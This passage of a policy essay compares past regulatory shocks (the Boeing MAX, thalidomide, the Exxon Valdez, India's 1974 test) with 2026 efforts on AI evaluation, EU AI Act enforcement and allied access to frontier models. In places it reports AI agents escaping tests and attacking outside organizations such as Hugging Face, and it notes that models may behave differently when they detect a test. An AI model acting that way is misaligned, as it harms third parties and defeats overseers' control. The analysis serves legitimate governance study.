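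EASA cleared the MAX ten weeks after the FAA, with some differences. It allowed European crews to disconnect a stick-shaking alarm triggered by a faulty sensor, and it temporarily barred certain high-precision landings. The delay was short because much of the European review had run alongside the American one.

The crashes led to an unusually open international inquiry and made Europe less willing to rely on the FAA. Governments could join the inquiry without giving up any control, because it reviewed the original certification and had no authority over when the aircraft would fly again.

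### Thalidomide and the long road to common drug tests

The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. By the time the company withdrew it in November 1961, it had caused severe malformations in roughly 10,000 babies worldwide.

Thalidomide never went on general sale in the United States. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the FDA from September 1960, did not treat sales abroad as proof of safety and kept asking for more data. She did use evidence from abroad, and her doubts grew when she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about nerve damage in patients.

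The scandal helped Congress pass a stricter drug law in October 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over prices, and his bill was in trouble until newspapers reported Kelsey's story. The law's main new requirement was proof that a drug worked, but thalidomide's problem was the harm it caused, and Kelsey had already kept it off the market under the old law. As with the nuclear conventions after Chernobyl, a disaster helped an existing proposal get adopted, although the drug law addressed its disaster less directly.

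Other governments also tightened their drug controls. Britain set up a committee on drug safety in 1963 and passed a full licensing law in 1968. A European Community directive of 1965 required member states to authorize medicines before sale, but each country still made its own decision. Regulators asked for different studies in different formats. Japan, for example, generally wanted clinical trials on Japanese patients. A company that had shown a drug to be safe in one country often had to repeat expensive work to sell it in another.

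In 1990, regulators and industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States founded the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH) to align their requirements for new drugs. They wrote common guidelines for drug quality, safety studies and clinical trials, and in 2000 agreed on a common format for applications. Members still approve drugs separately, and the ICH mainly lets them work from the same evidence.

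No new disaster on the scale of thalidomide prompted this. Drug companies wanted to stop paying for repeated studies, and American trade negotiators had pressed Japan to accept foreign data. While building its single market, the European Community had shown that several countries could agree on common requirements. The separate national systems probably helped too, because by 1990 all three parties had experienced regulators who could write a standard and check whether a company had followed it. Few governments could have done that in 1961.

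Thalidomide therefore explains the tightening of national control much better than it explains the later cooperation, which took 29 years and depended mostly on trade. The MAX has followed this sequence less closely. Europe and the United States kept their agreement throughout the grounding, and both had reason to, because Boeing sells in Europe and Airbus sells in America.

### What the AI institutes learned by testing together

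AI institutes began cooperating before any comparable incident divided them. In late 2024, American, British and Singaporean staff tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone could download, to see whether they got the same results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that scores on a set of school mathematics problems differed by more than five percentage points, even though all three used the same general prompting method.

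The teams exchanged code and records and found that their scores differed because they had set different limits on the length of the model's answers and used different software to extract the final number. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to Britain's 94.8% and the United States' 96.4%.

American, Singaporean and British testers got different scores for the model on a reading test, and debugging could not remove the disagreement. The Americans told the model to reason step by step and spent time improving their instructions, and it scored 82.7. It scored 77.5 in Singapore's test, which used basic instructions, and 73.3 in Britain's, which used basic instructions and no worked examples. The American figure better reflects what the model can do with skilled help, and the British one what it does with little help, so a government that received only one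 number could easily misread it.

The next exercise, in early 2025, covered ten languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) found that agreeing beforehand on prompts for the cyber tests saved time. But human reviewers disagreed with automated graders in several languages and wanted more detailed scoring rules.

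Agents made test results harder to compare. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which nine Network members tested agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking skill. In the fraud and leakage tests, the two AI graders disagreed with humans on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language. Human annotators sometimes disagreed with each other too. Each language had only 156 tasks, and the reported results came from a single run.

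Regulators can agree on a test score and still misread it. In some Farsi tests, agents resisted malicious instructions better than they did in English. The Canadian team suspected that the agents were less capable of carrying out the instructions in Farsi, and warned that they could become less safe as their Farsi improved. A foreign regulator who saw only the pass rate might have concluded that Farsi users had better protection.

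The hacking tests also had faults. A keyword search found signs of problems in the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. One task told agents to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was actually "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. The report's analysis finds that output randomness, controlled by the temperature setting, hurt Model E and hardly affected Model F, but its summary reverses the two, so anyone relying on the summary would adjust the wrong model.

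Testers also found that doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. This does not hold for stronger models such as Claude Mythos Preview, which was still improving at 100 million tokens. Protocols therefore become outdated quickly, and an institute that follows last year's agreed limit could badly underestimate a new model's capabilities.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined who did what in all three exercises. The institutes that led the exercises also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but there is no record that Kenya or Canada ran a model in any of the three, so national wealth does not explain this division of work. Automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff could spot errors in Kiswahili but had little control over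 the scoring tools.

The United States did not take part in the July 2025 agent exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no later published one. American participation had already weakened before the events of 2026 (Mythos, the June directive and the escaped agents), so none of them could have started the decline.

### What the July 2026 guidance settles

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science kept working on evaluation methods. In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed eight points on which members agreed, including that others should in principle be able to repeat an evaluation. In July 2026, the members completed their first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It came out of talks that began in 2025, so the summer's incidents did not prompt it.

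The guidance addresses several problems that the joint tests exposed. Under it, evaluators should record the exact model version, the company hosting it, the sampling settings, how much reasoning they allowed and whether safeguards were on. They should also keep full logs and report uncertainty. Evaluators who adjust prompts to get the best performance should do so on one set of questions and take the final score from another, since otherwise they may fit the prompts to the test and inflate the result.

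The hosting company matters because providers may run nominally the same model in a compressed form or with a shorter memory, which can change its abilities. According to the guidance, a model may also behave differently if it detects a test, and it may have detected one even if its output doesn't mention it.

But the members did not agree on one way to prompt a model. How much to standardize depends on the purpose of the test, so two institutes could both follow the guidance and still get reading scores of 73 and 83. With better records, a third government could at least see why the scores differed.

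The Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) appeared on 24 July, one day before agents in an AISI test began acting against real people. It covers automated tests of models, mostly of their capabilities. It leaves out in-depth guidance on agents, tests of safeguards, measurements of how likely a model is to misbehave, and studies of how much a model helps a human attacker. It also leaves out how to interpret results. Governments argued in 2026 about almost exactly the subjects it leaves out.

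The AI Security Institute says the members plan to work on agents next. Progress may depend on American interest. The guidance builds on a draft from the US standards agency, and NIST (2026) reported that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network while promoting rigorous measurement. This suggests that the US government still wants to influence the methods, even though it has become more reluctant to share models and results.

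### What recognition of AI tests would require

Members cannot yet rely on one another's findings the way aviation authorities do, partly because there is usually no certificate to recognize. AISI and CAISI produce findings but do not approve models for sale, so recognition would have to start with those findings, as it did with chemical data.

To accept each other's tests of AI models, institutes would need common protocols for the tests that matter most. For an agent, the protocols would have to specify the tools, the number of attempts, the token budget and what counts as success, and set a date for revising these rules. The institutes should still run some tests of their own design. When NIST described the American and British evaluation of OpenAI's o1 in 2024, it called the two institutes' tests "separate but complementary". Complementary tests keep some of the protection that a second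 method gives, but they do not show whether either institute's evaluation could have replaced the other's.

Governments would also have to disclose their test conditions to each other. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government contribution to the Network's work, recommends giving readers enough information to understand and trust a result. The Canadian institute would still withhold dangerous material, such as data on biological weapons or ways to bypass safeguards. A foreign authority deciding whether to rely on the result may need those details, even though it is reasonable to leave them out of a public report. The White House's halt to CAISI publications makes even ordinary disclosure harder.

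Partner institutes could reduce this conflict by letting a few cleared staff inspect full logs and hazardous test questions, under common rules on storage and onward sharing. The developer would have to agree too, since the logs may reveal its product's weaknesses. Without such rules, each government will probably keep its most important evidence to itself and share results from the least sensitive tests.

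Rights of access are hard to define. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not say what this means in practice, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They found that evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time.

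In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their firms. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asked how to make such access produce useful results. Access gives an evaluator only the chance to collect evidence. The evaluator also has to choose a suitable test, run it properly, repeat it and publish the result even if it is unwelcome. Kenya's part in the joint tests shows that an institute can contribute good material without being able to do most of this by itself.

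Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion, since it sells evaluation services and was preparing for embedded evaluation work, but the chronology supports it. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment with employee-like access, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate serious concerns.

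More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks that evaluators control their own reports, disclose the terms of their access and take no payment that depends on their findings. In November OpenAI accepted part of this. Six people from Apollo were to work inside the company for four months, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. Such explanations could show a foreign government how much an assessment had covered, which European regulators apparently could not see in the FAA's review of MCAS. However, the pilot covers only one company and does not give any government a right to enter.

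Whether AI regulators converge as drug regulators did may depend on who bears the burden of duplicate tests. The launches of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 were only 84 days apart. If two governments each took 30 days to test a model, one after the other, testing would take up 60 of those days. Developers would then have a strong reason to want one test that both governments accept, and to want it much sooner than after 29 years.

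AI regulators may lack the balance of commercial interests that helped regulators in other industries accept each other's tests. Europe, Japan and the United States all had drug companies that wanted to sell in the others' markets, and Boeing and Airbus each need approval from the other's regulator. Most leading AI developers outside China are American, so the United States has less to gain from recognizing foreign tests than Europe has from recognizing American ones. Britain can offer skilled testing in return, which makes an exchange of data on a few agreed tests more realistic than a promise to accept each other's decisions.

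## How rules made by one government spread or stay apart: oil tankers and the EU AI Act

Mutual recognition needs at least two willing regulators, but one government can change practice abroad by itself if foreign companies cannot afford to lose its market. After an accident, it sets a rule for everything sold or used on its territory, and foreign companies have to comply or leave. Those that comply often find it cheaper to meet one strict standard everywhere than to maintain two product lines. They then have a reason to want the same rule for their competitors.

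Other governments may adopt the rule, partly to avoid receiving the products that the large market has turned away. They may also resist it, especially if their own companies would bear the cost. In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the spread of rules from a large market the "Brussels effect", because many European Union rules had spread this way. In her account, the effect works best when the regulator can enforce its rule, when companies can't escape it by moving abroad, and when the product is hard to split into national versions.

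### Double hulls after the Exxon Valdez

On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. The ship had a single hull, so one layer of steel separated the cargo from the sea. A double hull adds a second layer a metre or two inside the first. This would probably have made the spill smaller, though it would not have prevented it.

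The United States had already proposed double bottoms for tankers at international conferences in 1973 and 1978, but other governments preferred cheaper measures. Congress had argued about a general oil-spill law for about fifteen years. After the Exxon Valdez spill, it passed the Oil Pollution Act with no votes against, and President George H. W. Bush signed it in August 1990. The Act required double hulls on new tankers using American waters and phased out most single-hulled ones between 1995 and 2010.

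In March 1992 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations body for shipping, amended its main pollution treaty to match the American law. The amendment required new tankers above a certain size to have a double hull or an approved equivalent, wherever they sailed. The IMO had twice rejected a weaker version of this requirement, so the American law very probably led to the amendment. It is about as clear that the accident led Congress to pass that law.

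The rule had force because American inspectors could examine arriving ships and refuse them entry, and because the country imported nearly half the oil it used. A tanker lasts about 25 years, and its hull can't be changed to suit each port, so an owner who ordered a single-hulled ship in 1991 would have had trouble hiring it out or selling it later.

The IMO could also act quickly. Technical amendments to its treaty take effect on a fixed date unless enough governments object, a procedure called tacit acceptance. This avoided a long wait for dozens of parliaments to approve the change, which was one of the objections to the Swiss nuclear amendment in 2015. Many shipowners disliked the expense, but most preferred one worldwide rule to a different one on each coast.

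The two rules never matched completely. The IMO accepted an alternative design that Japanese shipbuilders favoured, but the United States did not and formally opted out of the international rule. Owners could accept this because a double hull satisfied both rules.

The liability rules in the same Act did not spread to other countries. An international system already limited what a shipowner had to pay after a spill, and governments had negotiated higher limits in 1984, largely to persuade the United States to join. Congress instead let individual states impose unlimited liability. The 1984 terms never took effect, and other countries adopted similar ones in 1992 without the United States. Shell responded to the American liability rules by keeping its own tankers away from most American ports. The hull and liability rules came from the same accident and the same law, and applied to the same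 market, but a shipowner can insure against liability in American courts without changing anything about its voyages to other countries.

The European Union later used the same method. After the tanker Erika broke up off France in 1999, and again after the Prestige broke up off Spain in 2002, it pressed for an earlier phase-out of single-hull tankers, partly because it feared receiving old ships that the United States would no longer admit. The IMO brought its own deadlines forward both times.

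### What the Commission can demand from AI developers

When the EU passed its AI Act in 2024, it also set the date when enforcement would start. The incidents of July 2026 therefore did not create the AI Office's powers, but they gave the Office a difficult first case. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) appeared on 1 August, the day before those powers began. The European Commission had just listed the "systemic risks" that the new rules cover, including loss of control and cyber offence (Fortune, 2026).

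The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the detailed procedure. When the Commission orders a developer to open a model for evaluation, it can ask for the source code, the weights and the computers that host the model. It can also ask to inspect and alter the model's internal state while testers interact with it. Its access may equal or exceed that of the company's own staff. It can require the developer to switch off logs that would show what the evaluators did.

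Formal proceedings come later and may end in a fine. The developer gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings. The nearest equivalent to turning a tanker away from port is the Commission's emergency power to keep a model off the European market before it opens proceedings. The Commission can do this if it has provisional grounds to think the developer broke the Act and sees a risk of serious harm.

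The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million, which OpenAI and Anthropic far exceed.

The AI Office has few people for this work. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that it had 145 staff in July, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. The Commission wanted 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaign and research group, argued that the Office should focus its limited resources on the few companies with the most capable models. She also wanted it to use its powers early, saying the first three to six months were likely to set the tone for years.

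In August, the Office sent requests for information to developers of general-purpose models. According to Mätzler, developers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their additional duties under Article 55. The requests about the hacked organizations apparently came separately, in October. Constantin, citing a Euronews report, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office had judged them insufficient. On 9 October, the Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss models that had escaped control.

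By early December the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. Stanciuc reports that the proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. Officially, the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. It wanted to know, among other things, whether the agents had hit any organization based in the EU.

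### Does the Act cover a company's own tests?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents attacked outsiders during tests. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development on a model until the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such activity. He said its drafters had not foreseen agents escaping from tests, and that it was "a bit of a stretch" to say an escape puts an agent into service.

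Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes an unnamed Commission official who gave Euronews the opposite view. The official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could do so once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. The attack on Hugging Face affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares a model's escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

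That comparison gives a good reason to want a rule, but it doesn't show that Article 2(8) contains one. The exemption depends on whether the developer had released the model, not on where the damage occurred. The same paragraph does withhold the exemption from "testing in real world conditions", which sounds closer to what happened, but the Act defines this as trying out a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. That definition fits a planned trial much better than an accident.

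The European Commission could also argue that the models were already in use inside the companies. Its *General FAQ* on general-purpose models says a model can count as placed on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product or service for others. However, the Commission's guidelines on the subject do not bind a court.

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) set out the arguments on internal use several months before the incidents. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which sells evaluations. He starts from a recital, an explanatory passage in the Act, that treats a general-purpose model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for the developer's own use in the Union. So if a company's staff in Dublin used an unreleased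 model for their daily work, the Act might already apply to that model.

Article 2(6) also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly by analogy with EU chemicals law, where scientific research means work under controlled conditions on less than a tonne of a substance a year. Research aimed at a product doesn't qualify. If he is right, the exemption would not protect a general-purpose model that a company meant to sell. But Pistillo also accepts that testing before any deployment, internal or external, falls outside the Act, so his argument helps the Commission only if it can prove that a model was already in regular use when its agents got out.

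The more promising approach does not depend on whether the Act governs the test. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, applies this duty throughout the model's life, including development before release. If a company later sold the model in Europe, the Commission could ask whether it had managed the risks properly before the sale, and could treat what happened in the test as evidence about a product on the market.

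This approach would not cover Anthropic's unreleased research model, and it is weaker for any model that a company never offered to Europeans. The companies might also object that the breaches happened before 2 August, but the duties had applied since August 2025, and only the Commission's power to enforce them was new.

If the Commission loses, developers will have a reason to keep risky work in the exempt category. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) use the term "avoision" for conduct on the line between lawful avoidance and evasion, including ways of keeping an activity outside the Act's scope or within an exemption. For example, a company might describe a model as still under test for longer than it needs to. California has less of a problem here because its 2025 law on frontier models, Senate Bill 53, expressly requires large developers to assess and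 manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. Since OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in California, the state may have a clearer claim to regulate the behaviour that Brussels is trying to reach.

### What Washington and London proposed

The White House and six companies took a voluntary approach. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, on 31 January 2027, so the companies have to choose auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

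Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three main proposals before Congress in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so California's rules on internal use would stay in force.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main demands on developers |
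|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Assess and reduce systemic risks; open models to the Commission on request |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Form a safety team and hire an outside auditor |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Bill | Undergo evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Bill | Get approval before releasing an advanced model |
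| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Accept government evaluators inside the company; pay for harm from a model's unintended actions |
| British cyber bill | Government amendments tabled in October | Allow inspection and testing if ministers require it, on Smith's reading |

The SAFE AI Act, the most ambitious of these bills, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, although most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Its liability clause covers a model's unintended actions against third parties, which is close to what happened to Hugging Face. The summer's incidents very probably influenced that clause. The draft had one Republican backer. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but any of these bills would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

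Britain, like Congress in 1990, added its response to a bill already under way. The government had introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025, months before the first of the year's AI incidents, to update rules for essential services and their digital suppliers. The October changes added AI companies. If Smith is right that ministers could inspect a developer anywhere and test its systems, Britain would gain a power that the AI Security Institute has never had. In December the business secretary rejected mandatory testing, but that does not strictly contradict Smith's reading, because ministers could hold the power in reserve without making every developer submit every model. Developers could still reasonably doubt that their cooperation was voluntary if the law allowed ministers to compel it.

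### Demands that fit together and demands that collide

A developer could meet many of these demands together by writing one assessment of its model's dangers, containing its agents properly and running one internal safety team. Bot Mutiny lists the subjects of the EU's requests as security, external evaluation and monitoring how people use models, all of which would interest an American auditor too. As with double hulls, companies can satisfy several governments by following the strictest rules, if doing so also meets the looser ones.

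Outside evaluators are harder to share. Before the Commission appoints an expert to examine a model, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with that developer or any other in the previous twelve months. An auditor that OpenAI hires in December 2026 to meet the White House deadline may therefore not seem independent enough to the Commission for most of 2027. Few organizations can do this work, so the EU could have a limited choice of evaluators.

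The timing of tests need not cause a conflict, because American officials want to test before release and the EU's powers are strongest after it. A conflict would arise if the EU or the UK also insisted on a test before release while the US still insisted on testing first. Schiff's bill would make this conflict harder to avoid, because it would make American approval a legal condition of release.

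The sharpest conflict is over access to the model itself. The Commission can demand a model's weights. The June directive restricted even the use of two models, and weights are much more clearly an exportable technology. The United States had no general ban on exporting weights, but the Commerce Department could send a letter barring a single company from exporting them. A company that received such a letter during a European evaluation could face a European fine for refusing access and American criminal penalties for granting it.

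The EU's power over logs could cause a smaller dispute. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic asked outside testers to watch every cyber test live. The Commission may want a test that the developer cannot watch, so that the company doesn't learn the evaluators' questions. The Commission could monitor the agents itself, but Anthropic would then have to trust a new testing body to stop a run in time, which the more experienced AI Security Institute failed to do in July.

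### Which tanker conditions hold for AI

European customers give the Commission some of the leverage that American ports gave the United States. Soares lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral among the signatories of the voluntary code of practice. The code gives companies a way to show they comply with the Act, which applies whether or not they sign. Meta did not sign, and X signed only the chapter on safety and security.

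An AI company can leave Europe more easily than a tanker owner could leave America. It can keep one model out of Europe and sell the rest there, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld new versions of its Llama models from European users over regulatory uncertainty. Mythos 5.1 went only to American organizations at launch, for other reasons, so a European sales ban would not have hurt Anthropic much in that case, although Mythos was the kind of model Europeans most wanted to examine.

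A tanker has the same hull in every port, but a developer can give each country a model with different safeguards, so rules about a model's answers are easy to confine to one market. Rules about how a company trains and contains its models are harder to confine, because it usually develops each model once for the whole world. If the Commission won the argument over internal testing, its requirements would probably change what happens in Californian laboratories even without help from the US government.

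An inspector could also see whether a ship had two hulls. It is harder to check whether a developer has adequately reduced the risk of losing control of its model, and two competent institutes may reach different conclusions. Governments can copy the wording of a rule that requires this and still enforce quite different things.

AI has no counterpart to the IMO. The Network can publish advice on testing, but it has no treaty to amend and no procedure like tacit acceptance. If the EU's rule worked, other governments would each have to pass their own version, and the differences would accumulate.

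Developers have the same reason as shipowners to want one standard, because separate tests delay their releases. But they may not want the European one. American companies can also ask their government to resist it, and many of them would probably prefer the White House's voluntary accord as the common standard.

The greatest difference from the tanker case is that the EU is trying to regulate companies from a more powerful country. Liberia and Panama, where owners registered many of the world's tankers, could not seriously threaten the United States over its double-hull rules. When the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law in the summer of 2026, Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". A fine for OpenAI or Anthropic under the AI Act would invite the same response, and the Commission has to weigh that before it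 decides whether to open proceedings.

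## How shocks produce closed groups of trusted countries

A government that cannot build a frontier model or force a foreign developer to give it access can still ask for access. The United States has reasons to accept some of these requests, since refusing them all would lose American companies sales and lead allies to start paying for alternatives. But if it accepts every request, a rival's intelligence service may soon be using the same model. Allies usually don't want China or Russia to have access either. A closed group lets the supplier decide who joins, so its allies get the technology and its rivals don't.

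A shock can start this bargaining. It shows the supplier what may happen if it shares freely, and it often leads to a restriction, which shows allies how much they depend on the supplier. Excluded countries usually have no part in the talks.

### Nuclear suppliers after India's test

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert and called it a peaceful explosion. The plutonium came from a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used American heavy water. India had promised both governments to use their help only for peaceful purposes, and it argued that it had kept that promise.

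Exporters were already working on common rules. Since 1971 a committee of members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) had been drawing up a list of equipment to export only under international safeguards, and it published the list that September. But France, a major exporter, had not joined the treaty. France and West Germany were negotiating to sell countries including Pakistan and Brazil plants that could produce bomb material. If one exporter refused such a sale, it could expect a competitor to make the sale instead.

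In 1975 Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United States and West Germany began meeting secretly in London. France had made secrecy a condition of attending. The group, later called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, grew to fifteen members, and in early 1978 the IAEA published the group's guidelines. Buyers had to accept safeguards on what they bought, guard it, not resell it freely, and promise not to make any nuclear explosive. Members also agreed to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. They could not agree to demand safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear sites, mainly because France and West Germany objected.

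India's test very probably caused the London talks, which brought in France and dealt with sales that the older committee had avoided. But the suppliers did not yet accept the strictest rule, which was to require full safeguards. The group next met in 1991, after the Gulf War exposed how much equipment Iraq had bought for a secret weapons programme. In 1992 its members adopted that rule and agreed to control many items that also have ordinary industrial uses.

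Countries outside the group resented it from the start. The NPT had promised them the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology if they gave up nuclear weapons. A few exporters had then secretly added conditions in response to a nuclear test by India, which had never signed the treaty. The resentment grew in 2008, when the group, at American urging, exempted India from the full-safeguards rule even though it still had not signed. Countries that had signed and kept the rules could reasonably conclude that the terms depended on how much the suppliers valued a buyer.

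The Nuclear Suppliers Group differs from a closed group for AI in two ways. First, it separated countries with the technology from those without it, rather than allies from rivals. The Soviet Union was a founding member because it did not want new nuclear powers either. Second, the group was a deal between competing sellers, each of which had to agree to the rules. Most frontier models outside China come from US companies, so Washington can restrict access to them without asking its allies, and an ally that joins gets permission to use the models but no vote on the rules.

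### How Indonesia used its flu samples

Excluded countries can sometimes force a better deal if they have something the insiders need. For more than fifty years, countries had sent flu virus samples free of charge to a network of laboratories run by the World Health Organization (WHO). The laboratories tracked changes in the viruses and passed suitable strains to vaccine manufacturers. Poor countries supplied samples but often could not get the vaccines.

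By early 2007, H5N1 bird flu had killed more people in Indonesia than in any other country. When Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without her government's permission, she stopped sharing samples of the virus.

This gave Indonesia unusual leverage, because the virus kept changing and no other country could supply the strains infecting Indonesians. Without them, foreign scientists could not tell whether the virus was becoming better at spreading between people. The tactic was also dangerous, because if scientists had missed such a change, everyone would have been at risk, starting with Indonesians.

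WHO members called for new rules in May 2007 and adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework four years later. Under the framework, countries share samples of flu viruses that could cause a pandemic. Vaccine manufacturers that receive samples choose from a list of commitments, such as donating at least 10% of their pandemic vaccine to the WHO or reserving that share for it at affordable prices. Companies that use the WHO's flu-monitoring network also pay about $28 million a year, half of the network's running costs.

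Indonesia's refusal started these negotiations, and the 2009 swine flu pandemic probably helped to finish them. Rich countries had ordered most of the early vaccine in advance, as Supari had warned they would. Indonesia could also take its case to the World Health Assembly, where poorer countries have most of the votes.

Its leverage may not last, because laboratories can now rebuild a flu virus from its published genetic sequence. The framework does not settle whether companies that use only the sequence owe anything in return.

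### What an excluded country can withhold in AI

A frontier developer doesn't need anything comparable from most countries. It has already collected much of the world's public text, so its next model would hardly be weaker if one government refused to supply more.

In AI, the closest equivalent to a virus sample is evidence of an attack. If an AI agent broke into a Jakarta hospital's computers, the hospital's records would show the developer how its model behaved outside the laboratory. Indonesia could offer those records in return for access to the model. But the developer often has its own record of what the agent did, and a country that kept an attack secret would leave its other hospitals exposed.

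Some countries have much stronger leverage through hardware. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most of the processors and memory that AI developers use. Withholding this equipment would hurt developers badly, but it would also hurt the seller's industry and invite American retaliation. A large market such as the European Union can threaten to restrict developers' sales there. Countries with cheap electricity can offer sites for data centres, and Britain can offer skilled testers.

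Governments with something valuable to offer are therefore likely to be invited into a closed group, while those left out have the least to bargain with. The excluded governments also lack a forum like the World Health Assembly, since the Network is small and has no power over developers.

### Allies ask for access at Evian

The G7 (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States, with the European Union attending) met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June 2026. Three days earlier, the June directive had cut foreigners off from Anthropic's two most capable models. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued that wider access was in the United States' interest, because nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment. Macron expected progress within weeks, Stargardter reports in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*.

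The leaders discussed a scheme that would give "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, access to the models despite the restrictions so that they could strengthen their cyber defences. Stargardter credits the directive with prompting these discussions, although Trump's executive order of 2 June had already used the phrase "trusted partners".

Diplomats quoted by the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National called the talks "delicate and evolving" and presented the scheme as a way to keep China behind. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, appealed to the "mutual interest" of Europe and America. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said the technology's potential should be available to all countries, which a closed group would not achieve.

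Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* describes the scheme as a compromise that would rank Western countries, since one ally might get broad access and another little or none. It also compares the American approach to Washington's policy on advanced chips, where a total ban pushes allies to find other suppliers, while open sales may let the technology reach countries that Washington distrusts. The same reasoning explains why the June directive was hard to sustain and why its end did not restore open access.

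The leaders promised much less in writing. The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) asked finance ministers and central bankers to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI. It also asked the G7's group of cyber experts to share more information and identify best practices "as appropriate", and encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk to each other. It did not mention access to models or testing before release.

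Macron was more ambitious at his closing press conference, where he said several democracies would build a platform to set common standards for frontier models and share what they learned about security (Macron, 2026, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*). He said ministers would finish the work in September. He also listed the nine statements the leaders had adopted, on subjects from Ukraine to cancer, but none was specifically about frontier AI.

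In *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, Bitter (2026) overstates the written result by saying that the leaders unanimously agreed to "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models. The phrase comes from the G7 leaders' separate call on protecting minors online, where the evaluations are meant to measure AI's effect on children's safety, not to test models for hacking skill or loss of control.

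At the leaders' working lunch, Sam Altman of OpenAI told them not to cede their responsibilities "to AI labs like mine", and according to Al Majalla he called for an international forum to test models and assess their risks. The leaders gave him less than he asked for. OpenAI would benefit from such a forum because the company could avoid a different set of rules in every market. The forum would need access to models, but OpenAI was about to limit GPT-5.6 to partners that the White House had approved.

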